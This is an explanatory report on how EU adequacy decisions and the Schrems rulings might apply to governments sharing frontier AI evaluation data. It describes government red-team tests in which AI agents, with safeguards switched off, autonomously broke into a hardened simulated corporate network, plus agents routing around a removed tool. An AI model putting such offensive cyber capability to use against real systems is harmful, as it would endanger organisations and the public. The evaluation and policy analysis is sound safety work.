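# Adequacy decisions, the Schrems II test and the cross-border sharing of frontier AI evaluation data

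## What is in frontier AI evaluation data, and who shares it now?

An adequacy decision is a formal finding by the European Commission that a country outside the European Union protects personal data well enough for companies and public bodies to send it there without further safeguards. The protection must match the EU's in substance but need not be identical, a standard that lawyers call essential equivalence. The EU's top court has twice annulled adequacy decisions for the United States because of US intelligence agencies' access to the transferred data. The later judgment, Schrems II, named after the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, requires that a foreign state's access to transferred data rest on clear rules, stay within what is strictly necessary and be open to effective legal challenge.

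Government bodies that test advanced AI models hold results, transcripts and company secrets that would be useful to their counterparts abroad, but they mostly do not share this material in full. A finding of equivalence might let them do so. Whether it could depends largely on the material, because a table of scores needs very different protection from a working attack on widely used software.

### Models, tests and the governments that run them

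A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026. An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Evaluations range from a list of questions with a marking scheme to a simulated company network that the model has to break into. In the more elaborate tests, the model works as an agent, which means that it runs in a loop, uses tools such as a command line, and chooses each step without human direction. Evaluation data is everything that a test uses or produces, including the tasks, answers, transcripts, scores, any weaknesses found, and whatever the developer told the testers.

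A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its official name. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The EU's AI Office is one too, although it is also a regulator and is bound by its own secrecy rules.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, most of them represented by such an institute: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, as its emphasis changed. UK AISI, which coordinates the Network in 2026, wrote in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*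 that members had refocused on the science of measurement. NIST, the standards agency that houses US CAISI, states in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that American participation aims to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, all of which a government can pursue without sending confidential files to its partners.

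So far, the members have agreed on method. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of consensus points in February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check quality, for example by reading transcripts, and report their uncertainty. The same publication listed questions that members had left open, including what information evaluators should share. UK AISI explained that openness about methods can conflict with the aim of stopping others from reproducing a worrying capability.

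A fuller guidance document followed at a meeting in Seoul in 2026, which UK AISI described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, covers automated evaluations, which are marked by software, often another AI model. It excludes agentic tests and adversarial probing of safeguards, and so leaves out the most sensitive work. The members consider summary scores insufficient on their own. They advise evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its surroundings, along with the model version and settings, without which someone reading the logs later may not be able to interpret them. Ten governments therefore accept that a score without its transcripts is weak evidence, but their advice to keep transcripts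 does not extend to sending them abroad.

### One evaluation file in six parts

For example, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest cyber range the institute had built. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The accompanying technical report, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a test of whether models could discover and exploit an attack path by themselves in a network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in.

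*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the architecture. The network has separate corporate, management and research domains, with protections that include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches individual machines for intrusions. The models started on a computer attached to the network, with no login for the company's systems. Their only instruction was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research domain's administrator password.

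GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. These results have important limits because UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, no human defenders were watching the network, and one Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router misconfiguration also let the models disguise their connections as internal and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

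Suppose UK AISI's complete file on this test has six parts, and another Network member asks for all of it, with nothing redacted for commercial, security or privacy reasons. Some parts are based on the public report and others are illustrative.

| Part of the file | What it holds | Real or illustrative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores and costs | Success or failure of each run, with time, computation and price | Real; the main figures are public |
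| 2. Tasks with solutions | The full build of the simulated network, the objective, and working routes through it | The outline is public; the complete package is illustrative |
| 3. Full agent transcripts | Every command, output and written reasoning step of every run | Illustrative in content, though such a test normally produces them |
| 4. Undisclosed software vulnerabilities | Flaws that the model found in real products and that the makers have not yet fixed | Illustrative |
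| 5. Data on testers and study participants | Names, contact details, qualifications, individual performance | Illustrative |
| 6. The developer's confidential information | How the safeguards work and come off, details of unreleased versions, training methods | Illustrative |

The scores are the easy part. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and cost $168; for GPT-6 Astra the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, put the number of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs at 12, all successful. (The median run took about three times as long as that headline suggests.)

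Unlike most tests, this one had no answer key beforehand. The testers planted no attack route, so the only solutions are those the models worked out. A written-up solution would explain how to attack a well-defended Windows network. It would not transfer directly to most organisations, because the test network had no cloud services, which UK AISI noted is unusual today, but parts of it might.

Transcripts contain the same recipe in raw form, along with the evidence needed to judge the result. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. A foreign institute that doubted this, or wanted to work out how much the router mistake had helped, would have to read the transcripts step by step.

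The undisclosed vulnerabilities are an assumption, but a plausible one. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has had no time to fix. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities across a range of targets, though not in fully hardened ones. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold is to be able to develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. An institute that tests models this capable should expect to eventually learn of such flaws. Each is very valuable to attackers, including states, until the maker releases a fix.

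Zero Energy had no study participants, because the models worked alone and UK AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. The participants in the example come from another kind of test, the human uplift study, in which researchers compare people who have a model's help with people who have, for example, only an internet search. These studies produce records of how named individuals performed at tasks like planning a cyberattack. This part also includes the testers' identities.

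UK AISI tested the models with safeguards off, which ordinary users cannot do and which presumably required some cooperation from OpenAI. What OpenAI told the institute, if anything, is not public, so the developer's secrets described here are only examples of what a developer might disclose.

### What the institutes exchange now

The Network's most visible exchange is the joint testing exercise, in which several institutes divide up one evaluation. In November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) analysed the three exercises published by then. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in late 2024. The second was larger and tested how models behave in different languages. The third tested AI agents, and the Network published its results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, as the European Commission reported.

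The agent exercise is the closest the Network has come to sharing a file like the one above, and its design avoided most of the difficulties. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and the leakage of sensitive information, and one led by the United Kingdom on cybersecurity. By the report's count, the Singaporean strand had 158 tasks, of which 148 came from seven public collections. Kenya wrote the other ten, on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. The agents used fake tools that imitated actions without carrying them out. The report refers to the tested models only by letter, as Model A and Model B.

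The institutes translated the tasks into eight languages. Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform, while France and South Korea ran variations. Two other models graded each agent's complete record of reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and human annotators from the participating institutes then checked the grades for their own languages. Full transcripts therefore crossed borders. Sharing them was easy because they contained little that needed protection. The tasks were mostly public, the tools were invented and no developer was named.

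In the cyber strand, the institutes tested two other unnamed models on Cybench and Intercode, public collections of hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text. They varied the prompts, tools, number of attempts and token budget to see how much each changed the score. Under the standard settings, the better model solved about two thirds of the Intercode puzzles and a tenth of the Cybench ones. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods rather than judge or rank the models, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources also makes clear in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

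Public puzzles were a sensible choice for that purpose, but they differ greatly from the tests institutes now run at home. In February 2025, Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explained that the British institute was moving from adapted public puzzles to its own ranges, because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and rarely included defenders who might notice an attack. Agents in the joint exercise were capped at 2.5 million tokens, or 5 million in some runs, and the higher limit brought little benefit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about fifteen times that higher limit. The tests that governments can share without worry are increasingly the least informative about the strongest models.

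Even within an exercise, the members do not all hold the same things. Adan and colleagues reviewed every institute's documented role and found that the leads also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running a model in any of the three exercises. They may have had an undocumented role, and the public record does not show whether they chose this arrangement. But an institute that contributes tasks and receives outputs is in a weaker position than one that can rerun the test, and Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to reuse or rerun what it had helped to build. The United States, a leader of the pilot, is not listed as a participant in the agent exercise.

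A government that receives evaluation data may not be its only recipient. For its share of the agent exercise, the Australian government drew on researchers from five organisations: Data61 (an arm of the national science agency), the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and a university institute. This hardly matters for public benchmarks, but a sender with data on unpatched vulnerabilities would want to know about every organisation involved before sending anything to Canberra.

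Smaller groups of members also work together. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents mishandle sensitive information during 12 routine office tasks, partly to share expertise. UK AISI and US CAISI have written a joint paper on how to analyse evaluation logs. These are also exchanges of method. Fuller exchanges may take place in private, for instance between two governments with an intelligence relationship, and neither would have much reason to announce them.

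### Proposals for deciding what to send

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) is the most direct attempt to sort this information. It starts from the position of the UK and US institutes, which have frontier developers in their own countries and see more than the other members do. Sharing what they see can help governments agree on the risks, which makes conflicting demands on companies less likely, and it lets more institutes contribute to the research. But every additional recipient raises the chance of a leak, and developers who fear for their secrets may stop cooperating. Losing that cooperation matters a great deal where an institute cannot compel developers to hand over information.

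Thurnherr's procedure asks whether sharing a piece of information would do some good, whether a leak would advance AI capabilities or endanger national security, and whether the information includes sensitive company material. The answers sort it into three tiers:

- **"No Brainers"**, for sharing by default: lessons on how to run an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, definitions of AI incidents, and testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect.
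- **"Gray Area"**, for decision case by case: early research, forecasts of capabilities, detailed evaluation methods, and the results of evaluations once the model is on the market.
- **"High Trust"**, for withholding from the Network by default, though perhaps not from a close ally: results from before a model's release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and proprietary information such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

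The scheme classifies material by timing as well as content, so the same test result moves from "High Trust" to "Gray Area" when the developer releases the model. In the example file, the scores and the tasks with their solutions fall in the "Gray Area", and the developer's secrets fall in "High Trust". The rest does not clearly fit the scheme. A transcript is both a result and a detailed method for drawing out a dangerous capability. Undisclosed vulnerabilities most resemble the incident reports, which Thurnherr holds back because a detailed one could show thieves how to get into an AI company. The scheme does not cover data on individuals. Almost nothing in the file therefore qualifies for sharing by default, and Thurnherr thought in 2025 that the Network "in its current state" was not the best forum for material as sensitive as the incident reports.

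The Canadian institute began instead by asking who would read the information. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), it argued for as much openness as possible, with three exceptions. Evaluators should withhold from the public any dataset with dangerous content, such as questions and answers on making weapons or mounting cyberattacks. They should withhold what they learn from adversarial testing, because a full account would show readers how to defeat a model's safeguards. They should also withhold a large share of their test questions, since developers may otherwise train new models on them, which would make the scores mean little.

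Information withheld from the public may still be shared with others. The Canadian authors distinguish the public from trusted actors, such as governments and designated evaluation networks, and from developers, who need to know about weaknesses to repair them. They write that results documenting ways around a model's safeguards could go securely to parties with an established role in improving safety, such as the Network's members. Dangerous datasets could go to carefully vetted recipients with a legitimate need to know.

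This would allow more sharing than Thurnherr's scheme. Under the Canadian advice, an evaluator could send much of the tasks, solutions and transcripts in the example file from London to Ottawa or Tokyo. But the advice covers only the evaluator's own material, not personal data or a developer's secrets, which belong partly to others. It also doesn't define "appropriate controls" or provide a way to check whether a government has them. Membership of the Network seems to substitute for that check, but the Network admits members for reasons that have little to do with how well they keep secrets.

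### What redaction costs

An institute could send only a redacted summary. The cyber strand of the agent exercise suggests how much a reader may lose that way, because the institutes published their summary figures alongside what they learned about those figures from the records of individual runs.

The better of the two models hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the Cybench puzzles. Seah and colleagues had the outcome and token use of every completed run, and found that success levelled off before 1 million tokens and that the model used the rest unproductively. A government that received only the 81% figure might instead conclude that the model needed a higher token limit, and that an attacker with more money could get much more out of it. When the institutes took away one of the agents' tools, the agents often found a way round its absence, for example by issuing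 the missing tool's commands from inside a program written with the tool they still had. Scores fell only slightly, which on its own might suggest that the tool hardly mattered.

The same point applies to sensitive material, as a hypothetical variation on Zero Energy shows. UK AISI disclosed the mistake in the router's configuration. Suppose it had cut that passage from the version for foreign governments because the passage revealed too much about how the range was built. The scores would be the same and every remaining sentence would be true, but the recipients would believe that the models had broken in through the outer machines, and would think the models somewhat more capable than the evidence warranted.

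A government that receives the British file without its transcripts cannot catch such errors. It would know that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network for $168, but it could not examine how, or whether the same approach would work on its own ministries' systems. If the missing transcripts described a flaw in software that those ministries use, they would keep using the flawed software.

UK AISI also has reasons to worry about sharing the whole file. Once the file has left, UK AISI cannot control who reads it, whether the recipient's intelligence services take an interest in the vulnerabilities, or whether a foreign court or parliament can force its release. OpenAI and the people named in the file may also object.

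## How does a GDPR adequacy decision work?

Part of the example file is plainly personal data: the testers' names, the participants' qualifications, the record of who did well at planning a cyberattack. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets an organisation send such data abroad only if protection travels with it. The rules take up seven articles, which appear in full in the CNPD's *Chapter V*, a page from Luxembourg's data protection authority. Under Article 44, a transfer must not undermine the protection that people have under the regulation. The same conditions cover onward transfers, so a recipient cannot simply forward the data to another country with weaker rules. (Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also apply the GDPR, and data moves to them freely.)

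### Three routes out of the EU

Suppose a research company in Paris has run a human uplift study and wants to send the participants' names and scores to a partner abroad. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations* advises senders to check first for an adequacy decision under Article 45. If the partner is a company in Seoul, an adequacy decision applies, and the records can be sent there on the same terms as to Lyon. The Paris company doesn't need a permit, a special contract or research into Korean law. But as Rijo points out in *Explaining data adequacy* (2026), adequacy settles only whether the data can be exported, so the company still needs a lawful ground for using it, such as the participants' consent.

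Singapore has no adequacy decision. To send the records there, the company would have to provide safeguards under Article 46, and the participants would need enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. Most organisations in this position use standard contractual clauses, a model contract that the European Commission has approved in advance. The recipient promises to protect the data, and the participants can enforce that promise against either company, even though they did not sign the contract. Multinational groups can instead adopt binding corporate rules, an internal code that needs a regulator's approval. Public authorities have their own instruments.

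A sender that signs standard contractual clauses must also assess whether the receiving country's law, including its surveillance law, would let the recipient comply with them. The sender may also have to add technical protection such as encryption. Every sender must do this for its own transfers, whereas under an adequacy decision the Commission has already assessed the country's law for all senders.

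Article 49 allows some transfers when there is neither an adequacy decision nor a safeguard. The Paris company could ask each participant for explicit consent, after warning them of the risks. Other exceptions cover transfers that are necessary for a contract, a legal claim, the protection of someone's life or an important public interest that EU or national law recognises. As a last resort, a sender can rely on a compelling interest of its own, but only if the transfer is not repetitive and concerns few people, and the sender must tell both the regulator and the people concerned. These exceptions suit occasional transfers much better than regular exchanges. Public authorities exercising their public powers cannot rely on consent or contract, which are the easiest exceptions to use.

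### What the Commission examines

Article 45(2) gives a non-exhaustive list of criteria, none of which concerns trade. The Commission must look at the rule of law and respect for human rights in the country, and at its legislation, including the laws on security, defence and policing that give the state access to personal data. It must check that people can go to court over their data. The country must have an independent supervisory authority that works in practice and has the power to enforce the rules. The Commission must also consider the country's international commitments, especially treaties on data protection.

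The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together Europe's national data protection authorities, explained what this means in its *Adequacy Referential* (2017). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since replaced the Working Party, but the Commission still uses the document. The *Referential* covers both the content of a foreign country's rules and the means of making them effective. The rules should include most of the basic ideas of EU law, but they don't have to use the same terms. Organisations should collect no more data than they need, use it only for compatible purposes and delete it afterwards. People should be able to see, correct and sometimes erase the data others hold about them. Sensitive data, such as health records, needs extra protection.

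Two of these principles are important for evaluation data. One restricts onward transfers. The first recipient may pass data on only for limited and specified purposes, and only to someone who is also subject to rules that give adequate protection. If there is no adequacy decision for the next country, the first recipient is liable for providing safeguards. This gives the original sender some assurance about later recipients it doesn't know. The other principle is security, which the authorities covered in two sentences. Organisations should take appropriate technical and organisational measures, considering the state of the art and the cost. That may be enough for a customer database, but someone sending a file of unpatched software flaws would want to know far more about the recipient's physical security, staff and networks than an adequacy assessment is likely to reveal.

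On enforcement, the authorities wanted a supervisor that takes no instructions and can open investigations on its own initiative. They advised looking at its staff and budget as well as its legal powers. A person whose rights have been violated should be able to get compensation quickly and without prohibitive cost.

The referential ends with four guarantees that every country must provide when its police and intelligence services access personal data. The rules must be clear, precise and accessible; the state must show that its access is necessary and proportionate; an independent body must oversee that access; and individuals must have effective remedies. These guarantees come from the case law of the European courts, as does the standard of essential equivalence.

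### Brazil's decision, step by step

Brazil is a recent example. It passed a general data protection law in 2018, created a supervisory authority in 2019, and in 2022 made that authority independent and added data protection to its constitution. The European Commission formally declared Brazil adequate in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026), which gives these dates.

The public part of the procedure began on 5 September 2025, when the Commission sent its draft to the EDPB for an opinion. Twelve days later, Brazil issued a decree upgrading the status of its data protection authority again. The EDPB delivered its 145-page opinion on 4 November. The opinion does not bind the Commission, but it identifies gaps and can propose changes. A committee of member state representatives then votes on the draft and can block it. The committee approved this one, and the Commission adopted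 the decision on 26 January 2026.

The formal procedure thus took 143 days, but more than seven years had passed since Brazil enacted the law under assessment. Most of the work happens in talks between the Commission and the other government, before a draft is published. Outsiders can't easily tell which of its reforms Brazil made with the EU in mind. Kenya's talks, for example, began in 2024 and ended in November 2026, with the formal decisions still to come, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026).

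In assessing Brazil, the Commission pointed to specific checks on state access to data. A joint committee of the Brazilian congress can audit intelligence operations while they are in progress, and its members have the highest clearance. The data protection authority can audit any public body at any time, including the intelligence agency. Anyone, Brazilian or foreign, can sue over the handling of their data without first showing that they may have been under surveillance. Because surveillance is secret, a court that required such proof would turn almost everyone away. The Commission concluded that Brazilian authorities would interfere with Europeans' data only as far as strictly necessary, and that people would have effective legal protection.

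Brazil's data protection law applies only partly to national security, and the Commission relied on a 2022 Federal Supreme Court ruling, rather than plain statutory text, for the authority's power to handle complaints in that area. The Commission has to keep watching for a later ruling or a new statute that could change this.

### Review, suspension and repeal

An adequacy decision by the Commission binds the member states and their regulators. A national regulator that thinks a decision is wrong cannot block transfers on that ground alone. It must take its objections to a national court, which can refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* explains that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can ask the Commission to change or withdraw a decision at any time, but only on the ground that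 the Commission exceeded its powers.

The Commission must monitor each country continuously and carry out a full review at least every four years. In Brazil's case, it will meet the Brazilian authority and, where appropriate, the bodies that oversee the intelligence services, and it will publish a report. If protection seems to have weakened, the Commission tells the government and sets a deadline. If the government neither fixes the problem nor shows that there isn't one, the Commission starts the committee procedure again, this time to suspend, repeal or narrow the decision. In an emergency it can act immediately. It may also act if the government withholds the information needed to assess protection.

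Repeal of an adequacy decision does not apply retroactively to data already transferred. Senders can still make further transfers using contracts or the exceptions, if these are available to them.

In practice, reviews have been slow, and their results have been favourable. The Commission published its first review of Japan in April 2023, four years and three months after the adequacy decision. Its first review of South Korea came in July 2026, more than four and a half years after that country's decision, and the EDPB adopted a statement on the review that November. In January 2024 the Commission reported on eleven decisions made under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, and found that all eleven countries and territories still provided adequate protection. The oldest decision, on Switzerland, dated from 2000.

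An expiry date forced the Commission to decide whether to renew adequacy for the United Kingdom. After the UK left the EU, the Commission adopted two decisions for it in June 2021, one under the GDPR and one for police data. Unlike Brazil's decision, both had an expiry date, 27 June 2025. Britain was then changing its data protection law through the Data (Use and Access) Act, so three days before the decisions were due to expire, the Commission extended them by six months to give itself time to study the changes. The EDPB gave its opinion on 16 October 2025, according to eucrim's *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK*, and the member states agreed. The Commission renewed the decisions on 19 December, eight days before the new deadline. The European Commission's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025) gives as the reason that British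 safeguards remained essentially equivalent. The new decisions run until 27 December 2031.

The expiry date did prompt the Commission to review the decision again. But the Commission also let data keep flowing for six months to a country whose new law it had not finished examining, presumably because a sudden stop would have disrupted thousands of businesses. Once many organisations rely on a decision, it is hard to let it lapse, whatever the reviewers think of the law.

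### Who holds a decision, and what it covers

According to Rijo, sixteen countries and territories held an adequacy decision on the Commission's list in September 2026. Seven are in Europe: Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Andorra, Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and the Faroe Islands. Five are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina), and the other four are Japan, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand. The European Patent Organisation, which runs the European Patent Office (EPO), also received a decision in July 2025, the first international organisation to do so, according to the EPO.

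The overlap with the Network's membership is only partial. France and the EU itself need no decision. The other eight members stand as follows.

| Network member | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Australia | No decision |
| Canada | In force, for commercial organisations under the private-sector privacy law only |
| Japan | In force since January 2019 |
| Kenya | Talks concluded in November 2026; no decision yet |
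| Singapore | No decision |
| South Korea | In force since December 2021 |
| United Kingdom | In force since June 2021; renewed until December 2031 |
| United States | In force since July 2023, for companies certified under the Data Privacy Framework only |

As the Canadian and American entries show, an adequacy decision can be partial. Article 45 lets the Commission approve only a territory or sector within a country. The American decision covers only companies that certify themselves to the Department of Commerce each year and publicly promise to follow a set of principles, which the Federal Trade Commission can then enforce. US CAISI is a government body and cannot certify, and Canada's institute is not a commercial organisation, so neither could receive the Paris company's records under its country's decision. Brazil's decision covers both public and private bodies that are subject to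 the country's data protection law. Scope can also depend on the purpose of the data. Only the United Kingdom has a decision for exchanges between police forces, which come under a separate EU directive.

The Commission assesses a country's laws, courts and regulators. Once it finds them adequate, any personal data within the decision's scope may be sent there, whether it is a newsletter's mailing list or a set of medical records, and the Commission does not review individual transfers. An adequacy decision therefore takes very little effort to use once it exists, which is the main attraction for anyone who would like to copy the model. It also means that a single defect in the country's surveillance law can remove the legal basis for millions of unrelated transfers at once.

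A decision is also unilateral. The Commission negotiates with the other country beforehand, but the decision is an EU act about that country's law, and the EU can withdraw it without the country's agreement. The term "mutual adequacy", used in press releases, can obscure this. When the EU and Brazil announced such an arrangement in January 2026, each had made its own finding about the other under its own law, and Kenya and the EU plan to do the same. Either finding could cease to apply while the other remained in force. The advantage over a treaty is that each government keeps control of its own standard. The disadvantage is that the country being assessed has to let foreigners inspect its legal system, including its intelligence laws, and they may later change their minds.

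### Do the findings follow trade?

Critics have long suspected that the EU grants adequacy to countries with which it wants to do business, and recent cases fit this suspicion. The Commission proposed its adequacy finding for Brazil a week after approving the Mercosur trade agreement with Brazil and three of its neighbours, according to Brussels Signal's *EC wants closer ties with ‘natural ally’ Brazil* (2025), which presented the two as parts of one push for closer relations. Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* called the decision part of the broader trade partnership. Capital FM likewise reported that the data arrangement with Kenya should complement an existing trade agreement. The Commission is fairly open about the connection, and its own summary of the Kenyan talks, *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath* (2026), promises stronger digital trade and investment.

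Judging by its decision on Brazil, the European Commission thinks trade may be a reason for wanting data to flow but gives it no part in the adequacy test. At the start of the decision, the Commission accepts that data flows are essential to trade and international cooperation, but adds that transfers must not undermine the level of protection. It takes its standard from EU legislation and the Court's case law, and sets out its analysis of Brazilian law in more than two hundred numbered paragraphs that anyone can check.

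This is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism, because choosing whom to assess is different from deciding whether they pass. The Commission has limited staff, so it makes sense to start with countries to which Europeans send a lot of data. A trade agreement in the same month doesn't show that the legal analysis was wrong, and Brazil had started to build its system years before the Mercosur deal was done.

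It is harder to tell whether trade also affects which countries are found adequate, because not all the bodies involved are well placed to resist commercial pressure. The EDPB is independent, but its opinion is only advisory. The member states can block a decision, but their governments want the trade too. Parliament can object only on narrow grounds. The Court of Justice is the only body that can overturn a finding and has no commercial interest in keeping it, but it acts only when somebody brings a case.

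The American record makes the suspicion hard to dismiss. Much of the software and cloud computing that Europeans use comes from the United States, and the Commission has found US data protection adequate three times, in 2000, 2016 and 2023. The Court struck down the first two findings, the first after it had been in force for fifteen years.

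## Why did the EU's top court strike down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield?

Both rulings began with a complaint that Max Schrems, a Facebook user, made to Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner on 25 June 2013. He asked the commissioner to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States, after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that month how the agency collected internet communications on a large scale. Schrems complained in Ireland because Facebook's European users had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, which passed some or all of their data to American servers.

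The Irish regulator refused to investigate Schrems's complaint because it had no evidence that the NSA had looked at his data, and because the European Commission had declared American protection adequate in its 2000 Safe Harbor decision. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court. That court accepted that the surveillance served necessary purposes but thought Snowden had exposed a "significant over-reach". It asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's finding prevented a regulator from investigating such a complaint.

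In *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), known as Schrems I, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a regulator must examine a complaint of this kind whatever the Commission has found. The court also annulled Safe Harbor, although nobody had formally asked it to rule on Safe Harbor's validity.

### Safe Harbor and the missing findings

Safe Harbor was a set of privacy principles issued by the US Department of Commerce. American companies joined by certifying that they followed them, and by September 2013 some 3,246 had done so, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and Facebook. The EU law at the time, a 1995 directive, allowed transfers to countries with "adequate" protection but did not define the word.

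In paragraph 73 of Schrems I, the Court defined an "adequate" level of protection. A foreign country must in fact ensure, through its own law or its international commitments, protection "essentially equivalent" to what the directive guarantees when read with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Otherwise, anyone could escape EU law by sending data abroad for processing.

Paragraphs 74 to 78 set out what follows from this definition. The other country may choose different means, but they have to work in practice, so the Commission must study how the rules operate as well as their content. It must periodically recheck its finding, and judges may consider events after the decision. Because so many people's rights are at stake, the Commission has little discretion and the Court reviews its conclusion strictly. This strict review is a major reason adequacy decisions are fragile, since the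 Court will not defer to the Commission's judgment even after years of negotiation and approval by the member states.

Safe Harbor failed strict review because its principles bound companies but not US public authorities. A certified company had to disregard the principles "without limitation" whenever they conflicted with US national security or law enforcement requirements (paragraph 86). Europeans could complain to the Federal Trade Commission or a private dispute service about a company's conduct, but neither could rule on the US government's actions. The European Commission's decision contained no finding that US law limited the government's access to the data or gave people legal protection against it.

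The Court assessed this under the Charter. Article 52(1) lets governments restrict most rights only if the restriction respects the essence of the right and is necessary and proportionate. A measure that destroys the essence is unlawful whatever its purpose, so a court does not go on to weigh security against privacy.

In paragraph 94 the Court held that a law giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. The Court did not explain this at length, but the Irish High Court had reasoned that the right becomes meaningless if the state can read messages on a casual and general basis, without grounds that concern the particular person. For example, very little privacy of correspondence would remain if the state could open everybody's letters rather than only those of suspects.

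Paragraph 95 applies similar reasoning to the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter. A state may put conditions on lawsuits, but a law that gives people no legal means to see the data held about them, or to have it corrected or erased, violates the essence of that right.

The ground for the annulment, in paragraphs 96 to 98, is narrower than the verdict on American law that many people read into these two paragraphs. Before declaring a country adequate, the Commission must find, with reasons, that the country's law in fact ensures equivalent protection. It had not done so in 2000, so the decision was invalid, and the Court saw no need to examine the content of the Safe Harbor principles.

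The Court relied on the Commission's findings about American surveillance rather than investigating it itself. In November 2013, the Commission had reported that US authorities could process Europeans' data beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the people concerned had no redress. It had also concluded that Safe Harbor could not continue in its current form. But it warned that revoking the decision would harm the companies that used it, and chose to negotiate with the US. Safe Harbor was still in force almost two years later, when the Court annulled it.

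The Commission could repair this kind of defect by making the missing findings. In July 2016 it adopted Privacy Shield, with 69 numbered paragraphs on American surveillance law and written assurances from the Secretary of State, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Justice Department. The Court would now have to decide whether the findings were correct.

### What American agencies could collect

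Schrems's complaint had meanwhile gone back to the Irish regulator, and Facebook disclosed that it sent much of its data under standard contractual clauses, the model contract described earlier. Schrems rewrote his complaint in December 2015. He argued that American law obliged Facebook to make the data available to the NSA and the FBI regardless of its contracts. The regulator provisionally agreed and in May 2016 asked the Irish High Court to examine whether the clauses were valid. The High Court heard evidence, with the US government taking part, and in May 2018 referred eleven questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

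The regulator began its action before Privacy Shield existed. But Facebook argued that the new adequacy finding bound the regulator, which brought that finding before the Court. On 16 July 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the standard clauses and annulled Privacy Shield in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), or Schrems II.

The judges examined two American surveillance powers as they stood before later reforms. One, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, allowed the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States to obtain foreign intelligence. A special court had to review and approve annual certifications that described categories of information, but it did not decide whether the agencies had good reason to target any particular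 person.

The High Court described two programmes that ran under Section 702:

- **PRISM.** The NSA gave an internet company a "selector", such as an email address, and the company had to supply all communications to and from it. Some of these went on to the FBI and the CIA.
- **Upstream.** The companies that run the internet's main cables and switches had to let the NSA copy and filter the passing traffic. The agency could then pick out communications to, from or about a foreigner associated with a selector, and could see both the content and the accompanying records.

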